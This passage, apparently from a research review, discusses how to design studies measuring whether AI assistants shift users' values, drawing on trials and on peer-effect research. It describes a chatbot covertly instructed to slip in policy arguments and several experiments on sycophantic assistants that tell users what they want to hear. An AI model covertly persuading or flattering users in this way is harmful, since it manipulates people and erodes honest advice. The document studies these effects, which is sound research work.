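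The rarity of persuasive conversations does not explain everything, though. Velez and colleagues replayed each person's conversations from before the treatment to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their attitudes moved no further. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers did not randomise the openings. People who often talk about money may also have firmer views on UBI, which would hide an effect of the extra arguments. A trial could settle this by randomising the dose, for example by letting the chatbot argue weekly with some people and daily with others.

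The arguments were also short, which probably mattered. Sentences that mentioned UBI totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a similarly slanted chatbot, and attitudes moved by 0.17 SD.

The tenfold gap between the two effects also depends on when the researchers measured them. They measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, while many people in the covert arm had last encountered an argument weeks earlier. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of one conversation with an AI fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 by a later follow-up. If the overt effect of 0.36 SD shrank in the same proportion, about 0.05 SD would remain, close to the covert result. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks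 after the first, but cancelled it because the effect in the first was so small.

Some people in the covert arm noticed something wrong with the chatbot. Compared with the control arm, people in the covert arm rated it 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They used it just as much during the trial, but the researchers were paying them to use it. In an unpaid study lasting years, some people would probably leave a slanted assistant, and those who stayed would be the people it bothered least.

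### Intention-to-treat and complier effects

The 0.034 SD is an *intention-to-treat* effect, the average effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not the person received the treatment. It includes people in the covert arm who never encountered an argument about UBI. Excluding them would reintroduce self-selection, because those who did encounter one had talked more about money and work, and so differed from the control arm as a whole.

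The *complier effect* is the average effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it. Velez and colleagues counted someone as treated if the chatbot had argued its assigned side to them at least once. Among those who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert arm raised the share of treated people by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% exposure rate because some mentions of UBI did not include an argument for the assigned side.

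If the arguments moved these people by an average of *c*, and assignment did nothing to the other 49%, the average over everyone is 0.51 × *c* + 0.49 × 0. Setting that equal to 0.034 gives

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / difference in share treated = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is still only about a fifth of the overt effect. It also comes from very little exposure, since people who heard the assigned side argued at all heard it in fewer than three conversations on average.

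The division relies on two assumptions besides random assignment. Under the *exclusion restriction*, assignment can change attitudes only through the treatment as the researchers defined it. That may not quite hold here, because a hedged mention of UBI didn't count as treatment but could still have changed someone's attitude. If it did, 0.07 is too high. *Monotonicity* requires that nobody would hear the argument in the control arm but miss it in the covert arm. This is plausible, because the added instructions are very unlikely to have made the chatbot argue its assigned side less often.

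For values, a yes-or-no definition of treatment would rarely work, because an assistant that favours tradition across many subjects would expose nearly every user to some degree. Researchers could instead divide the difference in average value scores between the groups by the difference in their average exposure scores. If assignment to one version raised the average lean toward tradition by 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1, and people's own tradition scores by 0.01 SD, the estimate would be 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05 SD per full point of lean. This calculation assumes that each step in exposure has the same effect, and the flat result for predicted openings is a reason to doubt that assumption.

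### How much the UBI result says about values

Velez and colleagues list some limits that should have made persuasion easier and others that should have made it harder. They chose UBI because few people have firm views on it, and the payments and platform changes created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. However, they kept the chatbot's arguments restrained and did not train the models to persuade. Participants had also known the chatbot for only four weeks, and were aware that they were in a study and might meet persuasive content.

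The trial is good evidence that a company could not easily shift opinion on one chosen policy by slipping occasional remarks into ordinary conversations. Influence on values would probably work differently. An assistant that tends to put personal fulfilment before family duty, without anyone intending it, could do so in conversations about jobs, holidays, divorce and ageing parents, not just when one topic comes up. The control arm in the UBI trial also used an assistant, so the comparison could not show the effect of any tendency that both versions shared.

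In the covert arm, the chatbot always argued against the user's view. Commercial assistants more often err by agreeing with people, and years of agreement might harden the values they already hold. Detecting this would require a trial that randomises how readily the assistant agrees.

The result also can't be extrapolated to longer periods. If each eight weeks added another 0.034 SD, the total would reach 0.22 SD after a year, a large change by the standards of adult values, but if each remark wore off within days, the effect would stay near 0.03 SD. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out growth of 0.034 SD every eight weeks. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one within seven days. That looks like fading, though people who talked about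 money that week may have differed in other ways.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a trial that measured moral outlook instead. The 124 participants first judged a set of moral dilemmas alone. A week later, some of them discussed 20 dilemmas with a language model that had been given a moral outlook, and two weeks after that the researchers retested everyone. The researchers measured how strongly people relied on moral rules and how strongly on consequences, which is closer to values than an opinion on UBI. But one session devoted to dilemmas is more like the overt conversation than like daily use.

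### Changing the assistant's manner

Several larger trials changed how an assistant behaves rather than which side it takes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. In one, 2,028 people talked with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

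The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or talking about itself. They used a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations that pushes all its replies in one direction. By changing the size or sign of these numbers, they produced five versions, from cold to very warm. Users have a harder time undoing this method than written instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner, steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models with written instructions shifted by about four points. A trial on values also needs a method that is hard to undo, because people argue with their assistants and could persuade one to drop its lean.

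After four weeks, people with the warmer versions scored about 6 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, on their intention to seek AI companionship, but their emotional and social health was no better. The effects peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so a trial that compared only the coldest and warmest versions could have underestimated them.

The outcomes closest to values were this wish for companionship and beliefs about AI consciousness. People who used the warmer versions rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 5 points higher on actually being conscious or having feelings. In the single-session trial, warmth had no significant effect on the belief that AI is conscious. That belief is about facts, but it could change whom a person thinks deserves moral concern.

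Warmth may not be the only cause, because steering also made the model more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Its score on tests of this tendency rose from 37% to 89% across a steering range slightly wider than the one in the trials. Anyone who steers a model toward a value should check for similar side effects. Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a bonus to charity, but they are reporting those results separately.

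Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a way of communicating (text or one of two kinds of voice) with a topic (personal matters, impersonal matters or anything the person liked). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. None of these is a value, though time with other people is probably the closest, since it reflects what people choose to do.

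For a given amount of daily use, people assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics. People who used it longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. That second finding is only a correlation, since participants decided how long to talk. Random assignment prevents self-selection only in comparisons between the assigned groups, so self-selection can still bias any other analysis of the same data.

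Average loneliness and time spent with other people also fell slightly over the four weeks. Every condition involved a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether using one caused these changes. They mention holidays and the change of season as other possible causes.

Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of personalised relationship advice also lacked a comparison group that had no AI conversations. Afterwards, participants in all groups found it more acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from AI and to share intimate information with it. These views are closer to values than anything else in the trial because they concern how people ought to live. Without the comparison group, though, the rise could partly reflect answering the same questions twice.

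Comparisons between the randomised groups are safer. People whose model remembered earlier conversations, or had a profile of them, were less inclined than the others to say that seeking advice from AI is acceptable. Those whose model had a profile ended up more comfortable asking human experts for advice than those with the plain model. The researchers gave participants a short Schwartz questionnaire and a moral foundations questionnaire at the start, as material for the profiles, but didn't repeat them at the end, which would have taken minutes. Five days is probably too short for values to change, but a longer trial that already includes such questionnaires should give them twice.

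### Taking the assistant away

Zhao and colleagues paid 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants temporarily. A lottery assigned 306 of them to stop for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to stop for one day. The one-day break made the two conditions feel more alike, so people were less likely to guess which answers the researchers hoped for. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone.

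Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the control group. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference was 0.16 SD. The 14-day group also saw more people in person. The effect on loneliness was larger among people with older accounts, but did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day.

The trial did not measure values. The closest outcome it measured was sense of autonomy, which was 0.18 SD higher in the 14-day group at the follow-up. This difference does not show a change in values, because a person can feel more in control of her life without caring more about independence.

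In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, perhaps because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group less than $6. If the people who dropped out of the control group were unusually lonely or sociable, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured.

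In the 14-day group, 81% of those who finished the trial obeyed the ban completely. Dividing the measured effect by 0.81 would be a poor way to estimate the effect of full abstention. Someone who sent one message on the twelfth day counts as non-compliant but had gone almost two weeks without AI, which breaks the exclusion restriction.

A bigger problem for a study of values is that stopping use does not undo past influence. Suppose two years of use have raised how much people value independence by 0.20 SD, and 5% of this fades in two weeks without the assistant. The fading lowers the score by 0.01 SD. People also miss two weeks of new influence, which at the earlier rate is 0.20 / 52, or about 0.004 SD. The trial would have to detect a difference of about 0.014 SD and would almost certainly fail, even though the assistant had changed these people considerably.

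A two-week ban suits loneliness much better than values, because loneliness can respond within days to an extra dinner with friends. To test values, the ban would have to last long enough for new influence to add up, perhaps a year or more. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid, a year would cost about $2,080 per person. A ban that long would also attract people who can easily do without an assistant. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a small diary study of workers in South Korea, the researchers recognised that going without AI at work could cause stress, so they told participants in advance that they could quit at any time.

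Participants would find a partial ban easier to tolerate than a full one. Researchers could let everyone keep using the assistant for work and ask a randomly chosen half to take personal questions elsewhere. Donated chat histories would show who complied.

People who are barred from using an assistant will probably take their questions to someone else. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 8% of the 14-day group's written answers about social life mentioned turning to other people for help or company that the writer would otherwise have sought from AI. A ban therefore removes the assistant's advice and adds advice from friends and relatives, and either could cause a change in values.

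### Encouragement and natural experiments

Researchers who can't assign use directly can randomise an encouragement, such as a free subscription or a training course, and let people decide whether to use the assistant. Suppose 45% of people with the offer become daily users, compared with 30% of people without it, and the group with the offer scores 0.015 SD higher on independence. The complier effect is then 0.015 / 0.15 = 0.10 SD.

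An encouragement design relies on the same assumptions as the UBI trial but is more vulnerable to violations of them. If the training course praised self-reliance and this directly raised scores by 0.005 SD, dividing by 0.15 would produce an error of 0.033 SD. Weaker encouragements magnify such errors more. Monotonicity would fail if some people found the offer pushy and used AI less because of it. The result also applies only to people whose AI use would change with a free subscription, so it leaves out the devoted users who would have paid anyway.

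In a *natural experiment*, an outside event divides people into groups somewhat as a lottery would. The experiment is only as credible as the reason for believing that the event had nothing to do with people's values.

| Event | Comparison | What researchers have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| An outage | Users of the failed product and users of another one | Nothing else affected the two groups differently at the time |
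| Free access for some people | People who barely qualify and people who barely miss out | The two groups are otherwise alike, and nobody arranged to qualify |
| A staggered roll-out | Offices or schools that have the assistant and those still waiting | Both would have changed equally without it |
| A model update | Users of the updated product and users of an unchanged one | Both would have changed equally, and the update did not make people switch products |

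Outages usually last hours, which is far too short for values to change. They could still help researchers study outcomes that change quickly, such as whom people ask for advice when the assistant is down.

Free access is more promising because it can last for years. If a university gave subscriptions only to students who enrolled after a certain date, those who enrolled just before it would make a good comparison group. But many students in the comparison group would buy a subscription or use a free version, so researchers would need to measure how much the offer raised actual use and divide the difference in values between the groups by that increase, as with an encouragement.

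Staggered roll-outs suit a values study best if the waiting groups wait long enough for values to change. An employer with 40 offices might introduce an assistant in ten of them every six months. The first offices to get it are often those whose managers are keenest on new technology, and their staff may already have been changing in other ways. Researchers should therefore ask the employer to draw lots for the order, which takes little effort and makes the roll-out a randomized experiment. They also need to survey everyone before the first office gets the assistant. Even then, the waiting staff may use other assistants at home, and employees may ask an assistant at work few personal questions.

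A model update changes, on a known date, what the assistant says to millions of people. If monthly test prompts showed that the assistant's lean toward tradition had dropped from 0.3 to −0.1, researchers could check whether its users' own scores then began to fall relative to those of people using another product. If the update were the cause, the fall should be largest among people who had often discussed value-laden matters with the assistant before the update. If the fall were just as large among people who used the assistant only for spreadsheets, something else would more likely be the cause. Updates usually change speed, tone and accuracy as well, and another update may arrive before users' values have had time to change.

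AI companies can run better experiments than these because they can randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant. A company that kept two versions running for a year and linked each user's version to their answers on a values survey would have a randomised trial of real products. It would need its users' consent for this.

### Consent when the assistant is secretly altered

Participants cannot fully consent to a change that researchers are hiding from them. But if researchers announce which way the assistant leans, people will watch for it and the trial will no longer resemble ordinary use. The usual compromise is to tell people in general terms what might happen and explain the rest afterwards. Velez and colleagues told participants before they joined that they might see persuasive information, and set up alerts so the team could respond to unsafe conversations. The researchers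 list as a limitation that the warning may have made people more guarded.

At the end of their study, Akbulut and colleagues told participants, including those who had dropped out, which version they had used and why the researchers had kept it from them. Anyone could then ask for their data to be deleted. Kirk and colleagues gave people a button to end a conversation and report harm, provided educational material every week, and explained the aims of the research at the end. These are sensible minimum standards for a longer trial.

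Debriefing works less well when the outcome is a person's values. Someone who learns after two years that her assistant favoured security over adventure can discount its advice from then on, but she may already have turned down a job abroad. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping covert leans mild and switching them off when a conversation concerns a crisis, a medical decision or another choice that is hard to reverse. But this removes the lean from some of the conversations most likely to change people, so the trial would tend to underestimate how much an assistant without these limits influences its users.

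Researchers could avoid secret changes by randomly assigning willing people to use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as their main assistant for a year, with a free subscription, and telling them that the study is about whether the products affect their outlook. Everyone would receive a product they could have chosen themselves. But the products differ in many ways besides the values they express, and those values may be too similar to produce a measurable difference. The monthly test prompts would show in advance whether the values differ enough to make the trial worthwhile.

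The timing of the debriefing affects the results too. If researchers explain the lean as soon as the treatment ends, later waves measure what people think once they know about it, and some participants may overcorrect. Waiting another year would show lasting change more clearly but make the deception much longer. Researchers should agree on the date with an ethics board before the trial begins, and tell participants at enrolment when they will receive a full explanation.

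## Separating the assistant's influence from that of other people

A person who uses an assistant every day also has a partner, friends and colleagues, many of whom use assistants too. If her values change over two years, the assistant may have changed them, or the people around her may have. The assistant may instead have strengthened views she already held by repeatedly agreeing with them. Researchers who study college students face a similar problem when they try to work out whether students change because of their instructors, their fellow students or the institution as a whole.

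### Roommates and friends

Students often choose friends who already agree with them, so similar views among friends are weak evidence of influence. Similar views among roommates are better evidence if the university picks the roommates. The political scientist Logan Strother and four colleagues surveyed first-year students at two large American universities in August 2009 and again the following spring. Ellwood (2021), in *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time*, reports that 1,641 students took part and that the universities took some account of preferences such as location and smoking when they assigned rooms.

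The students did not move left overall. According to Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates’ political views* (2020), the share who called themselves liberal or far left fell from 47% to 44%, and the share who called themselves conservative or far right rose from 18% to 19%. Among students whose roommate had different politics, more than three-quarters described their own politics the same way both times. Of those who changed, more than three-quarters moved toward the roommate's views.

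That last figure probably exaggerates the roommate's influence. If a far-left student has a roommate with different politics, the roommate must be to her right, which is also the only direction she can move. Regression to the mean would therefore move many students toward their roommates even if the two never spoke. A fairer test compares students who gave the same first answer but got different roommates. Ellwood reports that the effect held when the researchers adjusted for the first answer. *College roommates influence each other's political ideology* (Strother, 2021) describes a small effect in which students tended to move toward their roommates' politics, whether the roommates were more conservative or more liberal than they were.

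Friends may have more influence than roommates. Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2020), in *Friendship Networks and Political Opinions*, studied students at Sciences Po, a French university that many of the country's politicians attended. Before classes began, the university sorted new students alphabetically into groups of about 16 for a week of games and tours. Being in the same group raised two students' chance of a lasting friendship by 17 percentage points. Six months later, friendship had reduced the gap between two students' political opinions by just over half a point on a ten-point scale. This estimate applies to pairs who became friends only because they shared a group (a complier effect). Averaged over all pairs in the same group, the reduction was only about 17% as large, or 0.09 points.

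Friendship mostly kept people's views from drifting apart and did little to bring them closer. The effect was largest for pairs who already had similar politics, and who often went on to join the same political associations. A study of assistant users could easily miss this influence. Two friends whose views end as far apart as they started may seem to have had no effect on each other, but their views might have grown further apart without the friendship.

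Friends and roommates can also affect what people do. Gomez and Pietryka (2025), in *Parents, Peers and Political Participation*, compared the voting of randomly assigned roommates. Roommates both voted or both stayed at home about five percentage points more often than chance would predict. For women, the roommate's influence was larger than the association with their parents' voting, while for men it was smaller.

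*Peer influence on West Point cadets' Civil War allegiances* examines a decision with much higher stakes. Among cadets from slave states who did not own slaves, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of peers from free states raised the probability of fighting for the Union by 7.6 percentage points. Peers had less influence on cadets with a larger stake in slavery.

*Neither influence nor selection* followed two groups of students at the University of Notre Dame and found no evidence that friends influenced each other's political orientation or that students chose friends based on it. Peer influence on political views is probably real, but it is modest and does not appear in every study.

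### Instructors

Testing the influence of instructors is harder because students choose their courses. *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?* (Baum, Endara and Paulson, 2026) used the records of 43,321 students at one selective state university. Among the 5,646 who answered the university's survey more than once, the share who called themselves liberal rose from 61% to 69% during college. Students who were liberal when they arrived took more courses with Democratic instructors.

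To separate the instructors' influence from the students' choices, the researchers compared students who took the same course in different semesters with different instructors. A student who needs introductory microeconomics in the autumn is unlikely to wait a year for an instructor who shares their politics. Voter records showed the instructors' party and the party students had joined by the end of college. The table shows how the estimate changed as the comparison became stricter.

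| Students compared | Change in the chance of being a Democrat, per course with a Democratic instructor |
|---|---|
| Any students from the same entering year and semester | +0.60 points |
| Students taking the same course | +0.04 points |
| The same, after adjusting for their earlier politics and other characteristics | −0.12 points |

Taking 3.2 more courses with Democratic instructors, an increase of one SD, changed a student's chance of being a Democrat by about −0.4 percentage points (3.2 × −0.12), which is not distinguishable from zero. The estimate is precise enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, an increase of more than 0.46 points. For comparison, 36% of students were Democrats at the end. In the humanities and social sciences, taking more courses with Democratic instructors slightly raised the chance of being a Republican, but this effect mostly disappeared when the researchers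 included advanced courses.

Fellow students had a small effect. When the share of liberals in a student's classes was ten points higher, the student was 0.5 points more likely to become a Democrat. Baum and colleagues think peers are a much more likely explanation than instructors for the leftward shift, but their own estimate gives this view little support, since even a 30-point difference in the share of liberal classmates would imply an increase of only 1.5 points. They rely mainly on other studies and on how students spend their time. Students reported 18 hours a week of social activities and 17 in class, and more of them often discussed politics outside class (39%) than in it (29%).

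The study also examined 435,000 course descriptions. Instructors who were Democrats were hardly more likely than others teaching the same course to mention topics such as racism or LGBTQ+ issues. But when the share of liberal students in a department rose by ten percentage points, the share of its courses that mentioned such topics rose by nearly five, because the department added new courses.

These results do not rule out an influence from teaching. If every instructor of a course presents the material from the same angle, comparing instructors cannot reveal that angle's effect. The researchers also knew each instructor's party but not what the instructor said in class. A study of assistants would have the same problem if it classified each model by its maker's reputation without reading the model's answers.

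### The campus as a whole

Students may also absorb what most people around them consider normal. In *College Socialization and the Economic Views of Affluent Americans*, Mendelberg, McCabe and Thal (2017) cite Eric Dey's 1996 work on the influence of peers, faculty and the wider social setting as evidence that prevailing political views on a campus affect individual students. Their own study followed 29,113 students from the richest tenth of families, at 359 colleges, who were asked as freshmen and again as seniors whether wealthy people should pay a larger share of taxes.

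By senior year, students at colleges where at least 59% of students were affluent opposed such taxes by 5.5 points more on a 100-point scale than students at colleges where fewer than 37% were, after adjustment for their freshman answers. The faculty's views on the same question were associated with a difference about half as large. This seems to conflict with the result for Democratic instructors, but it comes from comparing colleges that students had chosen, so self-selection could more easily explain it.

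After new leaders arrived at one college, the share of students who were affluent fell from over 55% to under 40% within a few years. Affluent students from the earlier period ended up 10 points more opposed to taxing the wealthy than those from the later one. This comparison does more to rule out self-selection, though it includes only 159 students.

Much of the difference seems to have come from prevailing opinion. When Mendelberg and colleagues accounted for the other students' freshman-year views on the tax, the association with campus affluence almost disappeared. Students who often talked about politics were no more affected than those who rarely did, but members of fraternities and sororities were more affected. This suggests that students learn what is normal by taking part in campus life, whether or not anyone argues with them. The researchers also cite an experiment in which being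 randomly assigned a politically talkative roommate had no effect on students' attitudes.

A campus can also contain very different social circles. *How College Makes Liberals (or Conservatives)* (2021) followed students at a mostly liberal institution and found that their student organisations and majors were politically mixed. Students moved both left and right, depending on the politics of the people in their networks and on outside influences such as family.

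A study of assistant users needs to measure the values of people in each participant's social circle. Researchers could ask participants to name five people they talk with about important matters, and invite those people to complete the values questionnaire in the first wave. Asking participants to guess their friends' answers would be easier, but people may wrongly assume that their friends agree with them. Researchers should also ask participants what most people around them approve of, and which of the five use an assistant.

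### Where assistants fit in

If the model is like the instructor, and family, friends, colleagues and other users are like classmates, then the company that makes the model is like the university, because it decides which version people get and what rules that version follows.

People may respond to an assistant differently than they would to a person who said the same thing. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with an AI and others with a human, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many described AI as unable to hold a real opinion, or as having a fixed one, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it. It is unclear whether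 these results extend to deeply held values, but they are a reason not to estimate the size of an assistant's effect from studies of roommates.

An assistant that agrees with its user differs from an instructor or a peer because what it says depends on what the user already thinks. Colleges also adapt to their students, but over years and for a whole department at once, while an assistant can adapt to one person within a single reply.

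### Experiments with agreeable assistants

Researchers call an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. Several recent experiments suggest that it pushes people further in the direction they already favoured. A 2025 paper by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), states its main result in its title, "Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence".

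A Stanford group published a larger test of personal advice in *Science* in March 2026. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), reports that the group gave AI models about 2,000 stories from an online forum in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again, so in ordinary life people may choose assistants that reinforce their views.

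*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how agreement could make someone more certain without any false statements. In its experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers", but a user believes it is "even numbers that go up by two". An agreeable chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. Her confidence rises even though the example fits both rules. Learning that 3, 7, 20 also fits the hidden rule would have shown her that she was wrong. Similarly, a user who thinks career should come before family might hear only about people who put their careers first and were glad they did.

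In that experiment, an ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's guess. Hall and Hart found a similar result in an experiment with 438 people, as Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose AI that agrees"). Participants discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more but felt they learned more from the challenging one, and the popular model's effects were close to those of the validating one. A standard assistant is therefore a poor neutral control in a trial that tests how an AI's agreement affects users.

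All of these experiments measured changes after brief use, so they suggest what to look for but don't show whether years of agreement change a person's values.

### Three directions of change

The assistant's own leaning, the people around the user, and the assistant's tendency to agree with the user can each move the user's values in a different direction. Suppose researchers measure attachment to tradition on a scale from 1 to 6, with a midpoint of 3.5, and the assistant's answers express a position of 4. The table shows how each influence would be expected to change four users' scores.

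| User's first score | Average of the user's circle | If the model's lean matters | If the circle matters | If the assistant's agreement matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | Down | Up | Up |
| 5 | 4.5 | Down | Down | Up |
| 3 | 4 | Up | Up | Down |
| 3 | 2.5 | Up | Down | Down |

Comparing users whose circles differ, as in the first two rows, helps separate the circle's influence from the other two. But in every row the model's lean and its agreement predict opposite changes, so they can hide each other. Leaving the circle aside, the expected change is

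change = *a* × (4 − first score) + *c* × (first score − 3.5) + *s*

Here *a* is the strength of the model's lean, *c* is the strength of its agreement, and *s* is any shift that everyone shares, for instance because they are getting older. If *a* is 0.15, *c* is 0.10 and *s* is zero, a user who starts at 5 does not move (−0.15 + 0.15) and one who starts at 3 rises by 0.10 (0.15 − 0.05). If instead *a* is 0.05, *c* is zero and *s* is 0.05, each user changes by the same amount as before, whatever their starting score. Researchers therefore could not tell the two explanations apart, however many participants they had.

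Researchers could distinguish the two explanations if some users had a version of the assistant that expressed a position of 3 instead of 4. Those users would end up 0.15 points lower than comparable users of the other version under the first explanation, but only 0.05 points lower under the second.

### The reflection problem

The influence of a person's social circle is also hard to measure, because people and their friends influence each other. When a whole group changes together, its average does not show who changed whom. The economist Charles Manski described this in 1993 as the *reflection problem*. It is like watching a person and their mirror image move together and trying to work out which one causes the movement.

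Consider an office where staff have different amounts of exposure to an assistant that leans toward tradition. In one possible account, people are influenced by their colleagues' changing values:

change = 0.10 × own exposure + 0.5 × the office's average change

In another, colleagues' values don't matter, but people pass on the assistant's answers:

change = 0.10 × own exposure + 0.10 × the office's average exposure

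If average exposure is 1, the average change in the first account equals 0.10 plus half of itself, which makes it 0.20. Half of that is 0.10, the same amount the second account adds, so the two equations give the same prediction for every person in every office. The accounts still differ, because in the first a colleague whose values changed for some other reason, such as a religious conversion, would also influence the office.

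A shared cause can change colleagues' values in similar ways even if the colleagues don't influence each other. A new manager may affect each of them separately, and so may an assistant that the whole office uses. If researchers simply adjusted for changes among each person's friends and colleagues, they could attribute the assistant's influence to those people.

Measuring friends' values at the first wave avoids part of the problem, since a person's later change cannot have caused her friends' earlier answers. The roommate study did this by relating students' views in spring to their roommates' views from the previous August. Room assignments were also nearly random; otherwise, the students' choice of roommates could have explained the link.

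Algan and colleagues point out that networks of friends offer another way to separate the assistant's influence from other people's. Suppose Ana knows Ben and Ben knows Carla, but Ana and Carla never meet. If researchers randomly change Ana's assistant and Carla's values then shift, the influence must have passed through Ben. At Sciences Po, influence reached friends of friends but no further. Ben might still have forwarded Ana's screenshots without changing his own mind, so researchers should ask about that too.

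### Chance differences between model versions

Randomly assigning users to model versions removes self-selection and helps separate the model's influence from other people's. If a random half of a company's users get an update, the two halves will have similar families, friends and jobs on average. This is like comparing students who took the same course under different instructors, except that the assignment is random.

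How much a version of the assistant affects someone still depends on what that person asks. Suppose a version leans 0.3 toward tradition on family questions and has no lean on other topics. A user who devotes 60% of her value-laden conversations to family gets an average lean of 0.18, and one who devotes 10% gets 0.03. Comparing these two users would mix the effect of the version with the effect of whatever makes people ask about their families.

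Baum and colleagues handled a similar problem by comparing the share of each student's sections taught by Democrats with the share expected from the student's choice of courses. If Democrats usually taught half of the sections of a student's courses but happened to teach 70% of the ones she took, only the extra 20 percentage points counted as chance. In the assistant example, both versions are equally likely, so the expected lean on family questions is (0.3 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.1.

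| User with version A | Actual lean | Expected lean | Due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of conversations about family | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10% of conversations about family | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Researchers then test whether the part due to chance predicts changes in users' values. They should measure each user's mix of topics before the update, because a new version may change what people ask about.

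A trial can separate the effect of an assistant's lean from the effect of its agreeing with users by varying both. One version would lean toward tradition and another would be neutral, and each would come in a more agreeable and a less agreeable form. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of these four assistants. If the lean matters, average scores will differ between the leaning and neutral versions. If agreement matters, scores will spread out more among people with the agreeable forms. The less agreeable forms could be instructed to give the same advice whichever answer the user seems to want, rather than to contradict people.

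### Randomising groups, then people

Even a randomised trial can underestimate an assistant's effect if people share what their assistants tell them. A *spillover* is an effect on people who were not exposed themselves but know people who were. For example, half the staff of an office might have an assistant that leans toward tradition. If they influence the other half enough, the difference between the halves could vanish even though the assistant had changed everyone.

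Researchers can measure spillovers between colleagues by randomizing twice. Suppose 200 offices agree to take part. Researchers randomly pick 100 of them, then randomly give half the staff in those offices a version of the assistant that leans toward a particular value. Everyone else, including all staff in the other 100 offices, gets a neutral version. Researchers would then measure everyone's values after a year.

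| Version and office | Average change in attachment to tradition |
|---|---|
| Leaning version, in a chosen office | 0.10 SD |
| Neutral version, in a chosen office | 0.04 SD |
| Neutral version, in any other office | 0.01 SD |

direct effect = 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 SD

spillover = 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 SD

total effect on people with the leaning version = 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 SD

A trial that randomized only people within offices would find the 0.06 SD effect but miss the other 0.03 SD, a third of the total. A trial that randomized only offices, and gave everyone in the chosen ones the leaning version, could measure a total effect but not separate its parts. Randomizing both offices and the people within them rules out the new manager as an explanation, because chance decided which offices got the leaning version. It does not show whether the 0.03 SD came from colleagues' changed values or from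 answers they passed on.

The size of a spillover probably depends on how many people in a group are exposed. Researchers could give the leaning version to a quarter of the staff in some offices, half in others and everyone in the rest. If the prevailing view in an office matters as much as it seemed to on affluent campuses, the effect might grow sharply once most of the staff have the leaning version. A trial that exposed only a few people in each office would miss this, and widespread use of one assistant is what most needs studying.

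Offices are convenient, but people may be more likely to discuss values with family and friends, so researchers could instead recruit households or whole groups of friends. The groups need to have little contact with one another, or the leaning version's influence will reach the comparison groups. Influence at Sciences Po extended to friends of friends, so checking that no participant has a friend in another group would not be enough. Recruiting each group from a different town would be safer.

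## Errors that look like value change

Even a study that separates the assistant's influence from other people's can report value changes that never happened. Some of these errors come from measuring the same people repeatedly, and others from who stays in the study and how they answer. Participants may also have the assistant fill in the questionnaire, a problem specific to studying people who use one every day.

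### Regression to the mean

Every score on a values questionnaire is partly luck. Someone who gets a very high score for tradition probably does value it highly, but a misread question or a family wedding the day before may have added to the score. Next time that push will usually be absent, so the score will tend to fall toward the average. If nobody's values change and the spread of scores stays the same, then

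expected later score = average + *r* × (first score − average)

where *r* is the correlation between the two waves. With an average of 4 and an *r* of 0.7, people who first scored 6 will average 5.4 at the next wave, and people who first scored 2 will average 2.6.

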